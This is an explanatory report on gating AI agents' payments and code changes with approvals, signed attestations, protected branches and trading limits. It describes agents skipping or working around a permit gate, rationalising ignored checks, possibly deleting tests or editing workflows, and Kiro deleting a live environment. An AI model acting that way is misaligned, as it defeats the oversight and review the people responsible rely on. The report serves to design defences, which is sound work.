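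The two standards work well together, with one describing the payment and the other confirming a recent login by the person who approves it.

Some proposals from 2026 would also help. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards, and they do not have the status of standards. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for a service to specify which details a program must get authorised. In the February version, the service returns the error `insufficient_authorization_details` and can include an object that the program may use directly in its next request. An agent that tried to pay before getting approval would then learn exactly which approval it needed.

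*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) describes a receipt showing that an authorised person approved one specific action, exactly once. Another organisation could verify the receipt without contacting the system that issued it. The design prevents the party who starts an action from approving it. Software teams and payment companies already sign comparable records for builds and purchases.

Government guidance has so far been more general. Zhang, Lee and colleagues note that in April 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance against giving agents broad or unrestricted access.

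### Checking what actually changed

An approved call can pass all these checks and still do more than the manager approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid in a database. The database has a *trigger*, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, and it adds a notification. The call reports success, although nobody approved the notification.

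The paper's system, EffectMatch, compares the approved changes *A* with the changes *E* that the call actually made:

*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification for 4711}

If the record of changes is complete and *E* = *A*, the outcome is *exact*. If the record is complete but *E* ≠ *A*, as here, the outcome has *diverged*. If EffectMatch cannot establish that the record is complete, the outcome is *indeterminate*. The work can continue only if the outcome is exact.

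For databases, EffectMatch runs the command inside an unfinished transaction, which the database can still undo. It finds the extra notification, cancels both changes and saves the decision, so a later program doesn't treat the invoice as paid.

The best evidence comes from 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers recorded the correct outcome of each task in advance, then introduced faults such as a missing change or an altered value. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with wrong results. A simpler system that cancelled changes only after a tool error accepted all 117 of the wrong runs. EffectMatch also made no wrong decisions in a larger test of 206 tasks, but there the "approved" outcomes came from earlier correct runs, which a company would not have for a new payment.

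Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also removed one protection at a time and each time ran a case designed to exploit the gap. The full system stopped every attempt.

| Protection removed | Result in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Check of who issued the approval | 20 approvals from the wrong source accepted |
| Single use | 20 duplicate effects |
| Link between the checked change and the saved one | 20 substituted changes saved |
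| Saved record of a mismatch | 20 later steps went ahead wrongly |

These cases show that the protections cannot replace one another. They were built to fail when a protection was missing, so they don't measure how often such faults occur.

The checks added about a millisecond to a typical task in a local test. They rarely interfered with the agents' work. Of 54 runs across three agent setups, 51 saved the correct result without changes to the system, and the other three did so after the researchers fixed how it handled the end of a run.

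*Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its system runs a command, reports the observed effects to an approver and keeps the resulting state if the approver agrees. The command does not have to run again, so it cannot behave differently after the approval. However, the approver is a language model and may misjudge the effects.

A bank transfer is harder, because the company can't make the payment provisionally and inspect it. EffectMatch can control the request beforehand and read the result afterwards, but it can't undo a transfer. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 unexpected title changes and blocked the next step each time, but the new titles stayed in place. If the bank's reply goes missing, the outcome is unknown, and the payment service should neither retry the transfer nor mark the invoice as paid until someone has found out whether the money moved.

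## How do software teams guarantee tests and review before release?

A software change is easier to control than a bank transfer because a company can build it, test it and throw it away without affecting anyone. Software teams have therefore long required a programmer's edits to pass checks before they reach the running product, and edits by coding agents now go through the same checks.

Suppose the invoice company asks a coding agent to change `pay_invoice`, the program that pays suppliers, to handle credit notes. The team keeps its code on GitHub. The agent edits a copy of the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the edit into the main branch, the official version. After the merge, a build server packages the main branch, and the production system runs the package.

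| Stage | Gate | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves its edit | A local hook that runs tests | Anyone who controls that copy of the code, including the agent |
| The edit joins the main branch | A protected branch that requires tests and reviews | Repository administrators |
| The team releases the new version | A deployment approval | Repository administrators |
| The production system starts the new version | An admission check that refuses unsigned software | Administrators of the production system |

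### From the edit to the main branch

Software architect Chris Richardson uses four layers of checks on his own coding agents. The first is a checklist in the agent's instructions (Richardson, 2026, *GenAI-based development platform*). Claude Code often gave reasons for ignoring problems the checklist turned up, such as that they were "pre-existing", so he repeated most of the checks in a local hook that runs whenever the agent saves a change in Git, the program that tracks versions of the code.

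The agent can still avoid the hook, because cloning a Git repository does not copy its hooks, and `git commit --no-verify` skips them. A local hook is useful because, like FORGE's scan before a push, it finds mistakes early.

Richardson's other two layers run on GitHub's servers, where the agent's local settings have no effect. One runs the tests after every push, and the other reviews the quality of each pull request. On a protected branch, GitHub can refuse to merge a pull request until the team's required checks pass and enough reviewers approve. Under GitHub's older branch protection rules, administrators can bypass these requirements unless the team turns on a setting that applies the rules to administrators too.

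A team can also require particular reviewers for particular files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. The invoice company could require a review from its payments team for any change to `pay_invoice`.

The tests are a weak point because they usually sit in the same repository as the code. An agent could delete a failing test, or edit the *workflow* (the file that sets which tests GitHub runs) so that the check passes without testing anything. The company should require a reviewer to approve changes to tests and workflow files too.

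### Who may approve an agent's change?

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can take a task and open a pull request by itself. The developer who gave it the task can approve the pull request, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it as well. This rule separates duties by treating the developer as a party to the change and not as an independent reviewer.

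| Who approves Copilot's pull request | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|
| The developer who asked for the change | No |
| Another authorised reviewer | Yes |
| Copilot code review, with default settings | No, because it only comments |
| Copilot code review, after an administrator allows approvals | Yes, until someone pushes new commits |

The last row describes a feature that GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September as a public preview, off by default. Administrators can allow it for a whole organisation or a single repository, and can restrict it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's, so an agent cannot get one version approved and merge another.

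Copilot can also review changes it wrote itself. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent, and the September announcement does not exclude them. With approvals switched on, Copilot might therefore both write a change and give the required approval. The company should keep the `pay_invoice` path off Copilot's list and require a person to approve changes to it.

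The rule about the requesting developer applies only to Copilot. If another company's agent works through the developer's own account, the developer is the author of the pull request, and GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. But if the agent has a separate bot account, the bot is the author, and GitHub may count the developer's approval as independent. Requiring two approvals from people would ensure that at least one comes from someone other than the developer.

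GitHub also requires a person to click a button before its test servers run workflows on Copilot's changes. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that workflows can have access to passwords and keys, and it advises reviewers to look especially closely at changes to the workflow files. The drawback is that nobody learns whether the tests pass until someone clicks. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to skip this step, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). A company that does so should first make sure its test workflows cannot reach the payment key. Otherwise the agent could write a "test" that makes a payment.

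### From the main branch to production

Teams can require a separate approval before releasing a merged change. On GitHub, a team can define a production *environment* and name up to six people or teams who may approve a release to it. The release job waits until one of them approves, and until then it cannot read the passwords and keys stored for that environment, which is a form of credential confinement. Another setting stops the person who started a release from approving it. Administrators can bypass these rules unless the team forbids that.

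The person who approves the release still can't tell from a version number whether the package contains the reviewed code. Someone may have changed the code after the review, or broken into the build server. To rule this out, the production system needs evidence that connects the package to each earlier step.

### in-toto's chain of signed steps

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *In-Toto*, designed a way to produce this evidence. It begins with a *layout*, a file in which the project's owner lists the steps, the people or machines that may perform each one, and how the output of one step feeds into the next. The owner signs the layout. For `pay_invoice`, it could contain the following:

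| Step | Who may sign | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The coding agent | Nothing | Source code |
| Review | Two people from the payments team | Source code from Write | The same code, unchanged |
| Test | The test server | Source code from Review | A test report |
| Build | The build server | Source code from Review | The finished package |

Whoever performs a step leaves a signed record called a *link*. A link is a kind of *attestation*, a signed statement that a given party performed a given step on a given object. The examples in *Securing Software Supply Chains with in toto* (Furuholm, 2019) show that a link's main fields are the command that ran, hashes of the files it started from (the *materials*), hashes of the files it produced (the *products*), and the signature.

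Before anyone uses the package, a verifier works through the records:

1. It checks the owner's signature on the layout, and that the layout has not expired.
2. For every step, it looks for enough links with valid signatures from the parties that the layout names.
3. It compares hashes between steps. The code that went into the build, for example, must have the same hash as the code that the reviewers signed.
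4. It runs any extra inspections in the layout, such as unpacking the package to look at its contents.

If any of these checks fails, the verifier rejects the package. An agent that tries to take a shortcut runs into one of them.

| What the agent does | Why the verifier rejects the package |
|---|---|
| Edits the code after the review | The hash in the build link differs from the one the reviewers signed |
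| Skips the tests | The Test step has no link |
| Writes the test link itself | The layout does not list the agent's key for that step |
| Deletes the Test step from the layout | The owner's signature no longer matches |

These guarantees depend on who can use the keys. An agent with access to the test server's key can forge a test link, and the owner, or anyone who steals the owner's key, can write a new layout that leaves out the tests.

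A link also proves only that a step took place. The test server can sign an accurate record of a failed test run, so the layout should include an inspection that reads the test report and rejects failures. The verifier still cannot determine whether the tests were any good.

Torres-Arias and colleagues evaluated the design on 30 real attacks on software suppliers, which together affected hundreds of millions of users. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (2019), a review by a cloud-software industry group, listed one public company case, in which the monitoring company Datadog used the system across the full pipeline for one of its products. It also listed an integration with the installer for Debian, a Linux distribution. Colyer (2019) notes in *in-toto* that the system secures the pipeline of a single product, but thinks extending the same checks to outside libraries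 would be a small step. This limit matters for `pay_invoice` if the agent adds a library that nobody at the company has reviewed.

### SLSA's levels for builds and reviews

in-toto lets each project choose its own steps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, instead sets common levels that a buyer or a gate can ask for. Version 1.2 grades how a team builds its software separately from how it manages its source code.

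The build levels concern *provenance*, a record of where, when and from what source a package was built. Level 1 requires provenance to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service has to generate and sign it, so a developer can't simply write it on a laptop. Level 3 requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from user-defined build steps. Protecting the key matters if an agent can edit the build script, because at level 2 a malicious script might be able to get the key and sign false provenance.

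The first source level requires basic version control, the second requires a preserved history, the third requires continuously enforced rules on protected branches, and the fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change. An approval from Copilot presumably does not count toward the fourth level, because the approvers must be people.

A high build level does not guarantee that a change was reviewed. The build service could produce correct provenance for a change that an agent pushed straight to the main branch. The invoice company therefore needs a source record showing that two people agreed to the change and a build record showing that the package came from that source.

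### Refusing to start unsigned software

None of this evidence stops anything unless some system refuses software that lacks it. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization does this at the last possible moment, when someone asks a cluster of servers to start a new version. The check works as follows:

1. The build server packages `pay_invoice` as a container image, a file with the program and everything it needs to run. The image's hash identifies it exactly.
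2. After the tests pass, the test system signs an attestation for that hash. A separate system can sign another one after it has confirmed the reviews.
3. An administrator writes a policy that lists the attestations an image needs.
4. When a request to start the image arrives, Binary Authorization looks for those attestations and checks their signatures. If one is missing, the cluster does not start the image.

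The check applies however the request was made. If an agent bypasses GitHub, builds its own image and sends it straight to the cluster, the image still lacks the signatures. Google uses a similar check on Borg, the system that runs its services, where it can require that code was reviewed before the company's build system packaged it.

The gate blocks nothing until an administrator changes the default policy, which allows every image. Even then, administrators can exempt certain images or choose a mode that logs violations without blocking them. For emergencies, a deployment request can carry a "break-glass" label, which makes the cluster start the image anyway and record the exception. An agent that can write deployment requests could add this label too, unless another rule forbids it.

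### A gate made of text and optional hooks

The computer scientist Christopher Meiklejohn learned how much the placement of a gate matters while using Claude agents to build Zabriskie, an app for following live concerts with friends. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate that required a *permit* for each pull request. The permit was a file that stated the scope of the change, rated its risk and pointed to evidence, such as passing tests. The server checked for the permit, and the agents had instructions not to treat it as optional.

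One agent read the rule, acknowledged it and opened a pull request without a permit. Meiklejohn responded with a longer instruction, then added a hook that blocked pushes without a permit. The hook worked only in copies of the repository where someone had run an installer, so he added an installer for that installer to get the hook installed more often.

Three more pull requests had missing or faulty permits. Some permits passed the hook but failed on the server because the hook checked the files on disk instead of the ones in the push.

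An attempt to strengthen the gate took 23 commits and caused new faults. The hook regenerated the evidence file at each push but did not check for uncommitted changes, so the server received outdated evidence. The next patch refused any push with uncommitted changes. But regenerating the evidence file created an uncommitted change, so the gate blocked every push, including those from the agent that had just installed the patch.

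Meiklejohn counted nine times that agents skipped, broke or went around the permit, and all nine cases ended up in the main branch. The server check had some force, since he mentions a pull request that couldn't merge while the check was failing, but the instructions and the optional hook were only advisory. Claude wrote most of the patches, and Meiklejohn approved them himself. He admits he read them as if a sentence in a file were a constraint on the system.

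An agent later added a heart animation to the live chat. The change met the gate's requirements, with a permit, evidence and passing tests, but it broke a rule of React, the library that draws the app's pages. Almost every page went blank as soon as it finished loading. The tests missed this because they checked only the loading screen.

This happened in April 2026, while the app's users were following a concert live. Undoing the change through a pull request would have taken about ten minutes, because the permit gate and the tests had to pass first. Meiklejohn instead rolled back three releases through Railway, his hosting provider. He later repaired the code and added a test that fails on any uncaught page error.

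The rollback was possible only because the gate did not cover Railway. An agent with a Railway key, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, could use the same gap to change the live app without a permit. An admission check handles rollbacks better because the previous version already has its signatures. The production system can accept that version again immediately, while a new, untested version still has to wait.

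### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of AWS went down for 13 hours after an engineer used Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make changes on its own, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

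Amazon publicly replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said it received no customer inquiries about the disruption. Amazon did not say in this reply whether Kiro deleted the environment. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

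The Financial Times also reported a second incident, which involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in the company.

But the two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. An agent with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can, so an overly broad role is a problem whichever of them uses it. Kiro's request for authorisation would not have supplied the missing second approval, because it goes to the engineer already using the tool, and users can configure which actions need it.

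Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access and staff training. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The rule would be much weaker if another agent could be the peer, or if peers reviewed only the granting of access and not each later change.

More outages followed in March 2026, this time on Amazon's shopping site. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, said Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to document their changes and get two reviews before release. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such a tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior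 and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Both accounts could be accurate if the two-review rule applied to every change on those systems, with or without AI.

### What strict limits cost a coding agent

Narrower permissions could have prevented the December outage, but they also make an agent's ordinary work harder. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much harder with Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to an existing test of coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 tasks, three times each, under three policies. The first had no restrictions. The second removed the agent's administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only and limited internet access to 205 domains. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents learned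 of them only when an action failed.

All 12 combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy, but the size of both effects varied widely. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, while its average cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. Each task was run only three times, so small differences between models mean little.

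Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, because they required something it forbids. The table shows how runs ended on the other 82.

| How the run ended | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

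The last row matters most for anyone designing a gate, because blocked agents hardly ever gave up. In runs where the network limits blocked something, the agent hit them more than ten times on average. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and found that workarounds explained nearly all the extra cost. For example, the agent would build a tool from source code when it could not download the finished version.

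These workarounds were harmless, and Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether the restrictions keep out a determined agent. But an agent that can't release its change in the normal way may also keep trying other ways, such as using a forgotten deployment key.

The tests caused some of the apparent failures. Five of the benchmark's automatic checks required details that the policy blocked, such as one exact installation folder. After the researchers relaxed these checks, success on one task under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 81%. A software team that tightens its agents' permissions could also find that its required tests reject correct work.

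A team can predict much of the drop in an agent's success rate before deploying it under new restrictions. On 50 of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The invoice company could likewise run its existing build and test scripts under the new restrictions first. Where a script breaks, the company can provide an approved alternative, such as an internal copy of a blocked download, so that the agent has less reason to look for its own.

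## How do financial firms guarantee checks before money moves?

Banks and brokers rely heavily on controls that act before money leaves, because a bank that pays the wrong party may have to go to court to get its money back. A software team, by contrast, can usually roll back a bad release. Some controls require a second party to release each payment. Others set limits that no order may exceed, whoever sends it.

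### Maker and checker

Under *maker-checker* control, one party (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) releases it. This is how payment software usually implements separation of duty:

1. The maker enters the payee and the amount, and the system saves the payment as pending, together with the maker's identity.
2. The checker compares the pending payment with the invoice or other evidence. If anyone edits the payment, it needs a new check.
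3. When someone tries to release the payment, the system compares that person's identity with the maker's and refuses if they match. It also refuses anyone who lacks the authority to release that amount.

This stops a dishonest clerk who has only one login. It stops honest mistakes only if the checker notices them:

P(wrong payment goes out) = P(maker errs) × P(checker misses it | maker errs)

Suppose the maker gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and the checker misses one wrong payment in ten. Then one payment in 10,000 goes out wrong. But if whatever misleads the maker always misleads the checker too, the checker catches none of the errors, and one payment in 1,000 still goes out wrong. The system can enforce the rule that the maker and checker have different identities, but it cannot make their judgements independent.

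### Three people approve the wrong payment

In August 2020, Citibank accidentally repaid a loan on behalf of the cosmetics company Revlon, three years before it was due. *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes how this happened.

Revlon wanted to pay its lenders only the interest they had earned so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that the money would not leave the bank.

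The payment went through Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker entered it, a checker verified it and a senior manager gave the final approval. The payment program, Flexcube, sends money to outside parties by default because most of its payments go there. The maker needed to change three fields to override this default for the principal but changed only one, and all three people believed that was enough. Citibank sent the principal to the lenders from its own funds and discovered the mistake the next day.

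Some of the lenders refused to return about $500 million. A trial court let them keep it, but the appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022. Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's case page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

The team followed every step. Three different people approved the payment, and the team knew that the principal was supposed to stay in the bank. A fourth approver who believed the same thing about the software would have approved it too.

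Flexcube could have provided a more useful check by showing each approver how much money was about to leave the bank, calculated from the transaction itself. A program could also have compared the outgoing payment with the money Revlon had supplied, which covered only the interest, and blocked the excess of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Two agents as maker and checker

The invoice company might want to replace the finance manager with a second agent as checker. Whether this adds any protection depends on what the two agents share.

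If the agent that enters a payment and the agent that releases it share a credential, the payment system receives the same identity for both steps and should refuse the release. Separate logins do not help if both are in a store that either agent can read. One agent could then enter the payment under the first login and release it under the second, and the system would record two parties.

If two agents share an operator, one person may be able to instruct both or change their settings. An employee who wants to pay a fake supplier could tell one agent to enter the payment and the other to approve it. The company should treat both agents' actions as the employee's own and require someone else to release the payment.

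If two agents share a model, a false statement on an invoice may fool both for the same reason. Using models from different developers might reduce this risk, but both agents would still read the same statement.

Giving the checker different evidence would help more. The second agent could compare the account number with the supplier's record in the company's own database, without seeing the invoice or the first agent's explanation. An ordinary program can do this comparison even more reliably, because the wording of an invoice can't affect its result. A person could then handle the questions that need judgement, such as whether a new supplier is genuine.

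### Limits at the last point before the market

A person cannot approve each order when a firm sends thousands a second. Stock exchanges accept orders only from firms with *market access*, mostly brokers, and a faulty program at one of them can do great damage before anyone notices. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to control this risk automatically.

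The rule requires controls that are reasonably designed to stop several kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, either individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that would break other regulatory requirements

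With narrow exceptions, the broker must have *direct and exclusive control* over these controls, so a customer who trades through the broker's connection cannot supply its own filter, raise its own limit or send orders around the check. These restrictions are close to what Anderson required of a reference monitor. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

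The equivalent for the invoice company would be a payment service that limits how much the agent can pay each day and also requires approval for each payment. The daily limit would still apply if the agent obtained approvals it should not have.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

The worst known failure of such controls happened at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the causes. It is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

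The router, SMARS, split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight updated it for a new trading program and reused an old flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. A technician installed the update on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one, where the flag still activated Power Peg.

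Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The function therefore no longer stopped when an order was filled, and the eighth server kept sending new orders for shares that the customers had already received.

Knight did have controls. Its customer interface, its order management system and its system for trading internally all checked for erroneous orders. But these checks came before SMARS, and SMARS created the bad orders:

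customer order → checks → SMARS → exchange

The 212 orders that entered SMARS were valid. The SEC describes, as an example, a control that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This check would not have needed to recognise the old flag, the missed server or any other specific fault.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but the limit didn't stop them because Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, and a person had to watch it. That person also had to know the limits, because the tool did not display them, and the tool fell behind when trading was heavy.

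Knight had time to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent its staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because the old Power Peg code then ran on those servers too.

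A second technician could have found the missed server, and the SEC notes that even a simple double-check might have averted the event. That would have been maker-checker control applied to a software release. But reviewers catch only the faults they think to look for, whereas a limit on outgoing orders would have contained the damage from any fault inside SMARS.

The market access rule was already in force at the time, and Knight's staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm's controls complied with it. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

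An agent's payment tool could fail in a similar way. Even if the company checks every request the agent sends, a bug inside the tool could send each payment several times. The payment service should therefore compare outgoing payments with approved invoices and stop when they no longer match.

### Warnings that one click could dismiss

Ten years after Knight's loss, a trader at Citigroup's broker in London entered a number in the wrong box. The case is unusually useful because the trading software had both hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. The account below draws on the *Final Notices* (2024) from the two regulators that investigated, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority.

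On 2 May 2022, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The software accepted either a value or a quantity, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. This created orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, who expected 58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

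| Control | What it did |
|---|---|
| Hard block on any stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft block on any basket above $100 million | Reported that it could not find the basket's value, and the trader overrode it |
| Soft blocks on individual stocks, by value and by share of normal trading volume | Produced most of the 711 warnings, and the trader overrode them all |
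| Final confirmation showing about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Automatic suspensions in the execution system | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |

The 711 warnings appeared in a single box that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could override all the soft warnings with one button, without scrolling down. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list.

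A longer or more urgent message might have made the trader look again, but the final confirmation showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one. The regulators considered the lack of a hard block more important. A hard block had prevented Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York from sending oversized baskets since 2013, and its limit stood at $4 billion. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA found that with one, the software would have cancelled the entire basket.

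The existing hard blocks failed because each one checked only a single stock. The basket averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, below the $2 billion limit, so most of the orders passed. An agent could get around a $5,000 approval threshold in the same way, even by accident, by splitting the $48,000 invoice into ten payments of $4,800. The payment service would have to add up related payments before applying the threshold.

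Another block refused any order above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but only if the order was going directly to an exchange. Orders that went through Citigroup's execution algorithms, as these did, got only a warning. According to the FCA, the same block on the algorithm route would also have cancelled the whole basket.

The soft block on the basket's total value had no price data, so it could not do its calculation, but the software still let the trader continue. A gate with a fail-safe default would have refused the basket until the data came back. This would sometimes delay good orders when a feed is down, but that is also when the other displays are least reliable.

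Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed a strange position in another system and cancelled the orders, about 14 minutes after entering them. One index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The algorithm was spreading the orders over the whole day, which probably prevented far greater damage. For payments that are not urgent, a short delay between release and execution could give people a similar chance to cancel.

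Human monitoring did not help in time. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

Some of the controls had also become weaker over time. One control suspends trading in a stock when its price moves too far. Staff raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders in equity derivatives had changed the maximum order value in a different system 985 times in about a year, without the approval that company policy required. A limit does little to constrain traders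 who can raise it themselves, and temporary increases should expire automatically.

The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total. Within two weeks of the incident, the firm had added the $4 billion basket block in London, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%.

These cases indicate how regulators might treat an agent's mistakes. A program generated Knight's bad orders and a person typed Citigroup's, yet regulators penalised both firms for missing or weak controls. The rule that Citigroup broke requires trading systems to prevent erroneous orders, whether or not a person typed them. Some of the British guidance is narrower and refers specifically to manual input errors, which might not cover an agent's entry. Under the broader rule, though, a firm would have difficulty excusing a bad order by arguing that the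 agent chose to send it.

### Enforcing the order of an agent's steps

Limits on payment size would not stop an agent from making a normal-sized payment before anyone approves it. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (July 2026) describes a control for this problem, called Tool Sequence Guardrails.

The example is a transfer with four steps: verify the customer's identity, validate the account, approve the transaction and execute the transfer. A control layer between the agent and the company's systems checks each tool call before it runs. It asks three questions:

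- Have the required earlier steps finished?
- Does this action belong at the current point in the workflow?
- Has the agent already used up the permitted number of attempts?

As with FORGE, a refusal names the missing step so that the agent can complete it. Teams can write the rules in a configuration file instead of building each sequence into the code.

This is the state machine from the theory of enforcement, with a counter added. A counter that allows one transfer per approval would also block the kind of repetition that ruined Knight, provided the layer sat after the component that repeats.

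American Express presents the guardrails as an architectural pattern and reports no test results or measurements from its own business. The tests of STAGE at the Canadian bank BMO are better evidence that a program should control the order of steps in financial work. The American Express layer, like any gate, also needs evidence from a source other than the agent that each step was completed.

The invoice company needs separate controls for the order of steps and the size of transactions. The layer would have let the Citigroup trader's basket through if every required step had taken place, and a limit on basket size would have let a small unapproved payment through.

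### Signed mandates for agents that shop

A company's payment service can look up an approval in the company's own records, but a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent has no such records. According to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) documentation, current payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent places the order, the shop cannot tell whether the user authorised that purchase.

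AP2, which Google developed, addresses this with *mandates*, signed digital statements of what the user has authorised. *Agent Payments Protocol*, an unofficial guide on the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, describes two of them. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user wants to buy and under what conditions, and a Payment Mandate covers the amount, means of payment and timing. Mandates resemble the bound approval for the $48,000 invoice, except that the parties checking them belong to different organisations.

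If the user is present, they sign for the purchase themselves. For purchases made while the user is away, the user first signs an *open* mandate authorising the agent's key, and the agent later uses that key to sign for the specific purchase, according to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from the payments vendor Eco.

Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for at most $300 and signs an open mandate to that effect. The tickets go on sale at 3 a.m., and the agent finds a pair for $280. A verifier can work backwards from the purchase:

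1. The agent's signature matches the purchase, so nobody has altered it since the agent signed.
2. The open mandate names the agent's key.
3. The user's signature on the open mandate is valid.
4. Two tickets for $280 are within the mandate's conditions.

If the agent tries to buy a pair for $340, the fourth check fails.

The division between the two mandates suggests that the merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which shows that the user authorised these goods on these terms, while the payment network checks the Payment Mandate, which shows that it may charge this amount to this card. The format also lets the holder reveal only the parts a verifier needs, so a network could confirm the amount without learning which concert the user is going to.

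A valid chain of signatures still leaves gaps. Eco points out that AP2 does not establish which agent is acting; a separate Visa protocol covers that. An open mandate is also a standing approval, and a broad one gives the agent a lot of discretion. If a user signed for "concert tickets, up to $2,000", the agent could buy seats the user never wanted, and every check would pass.

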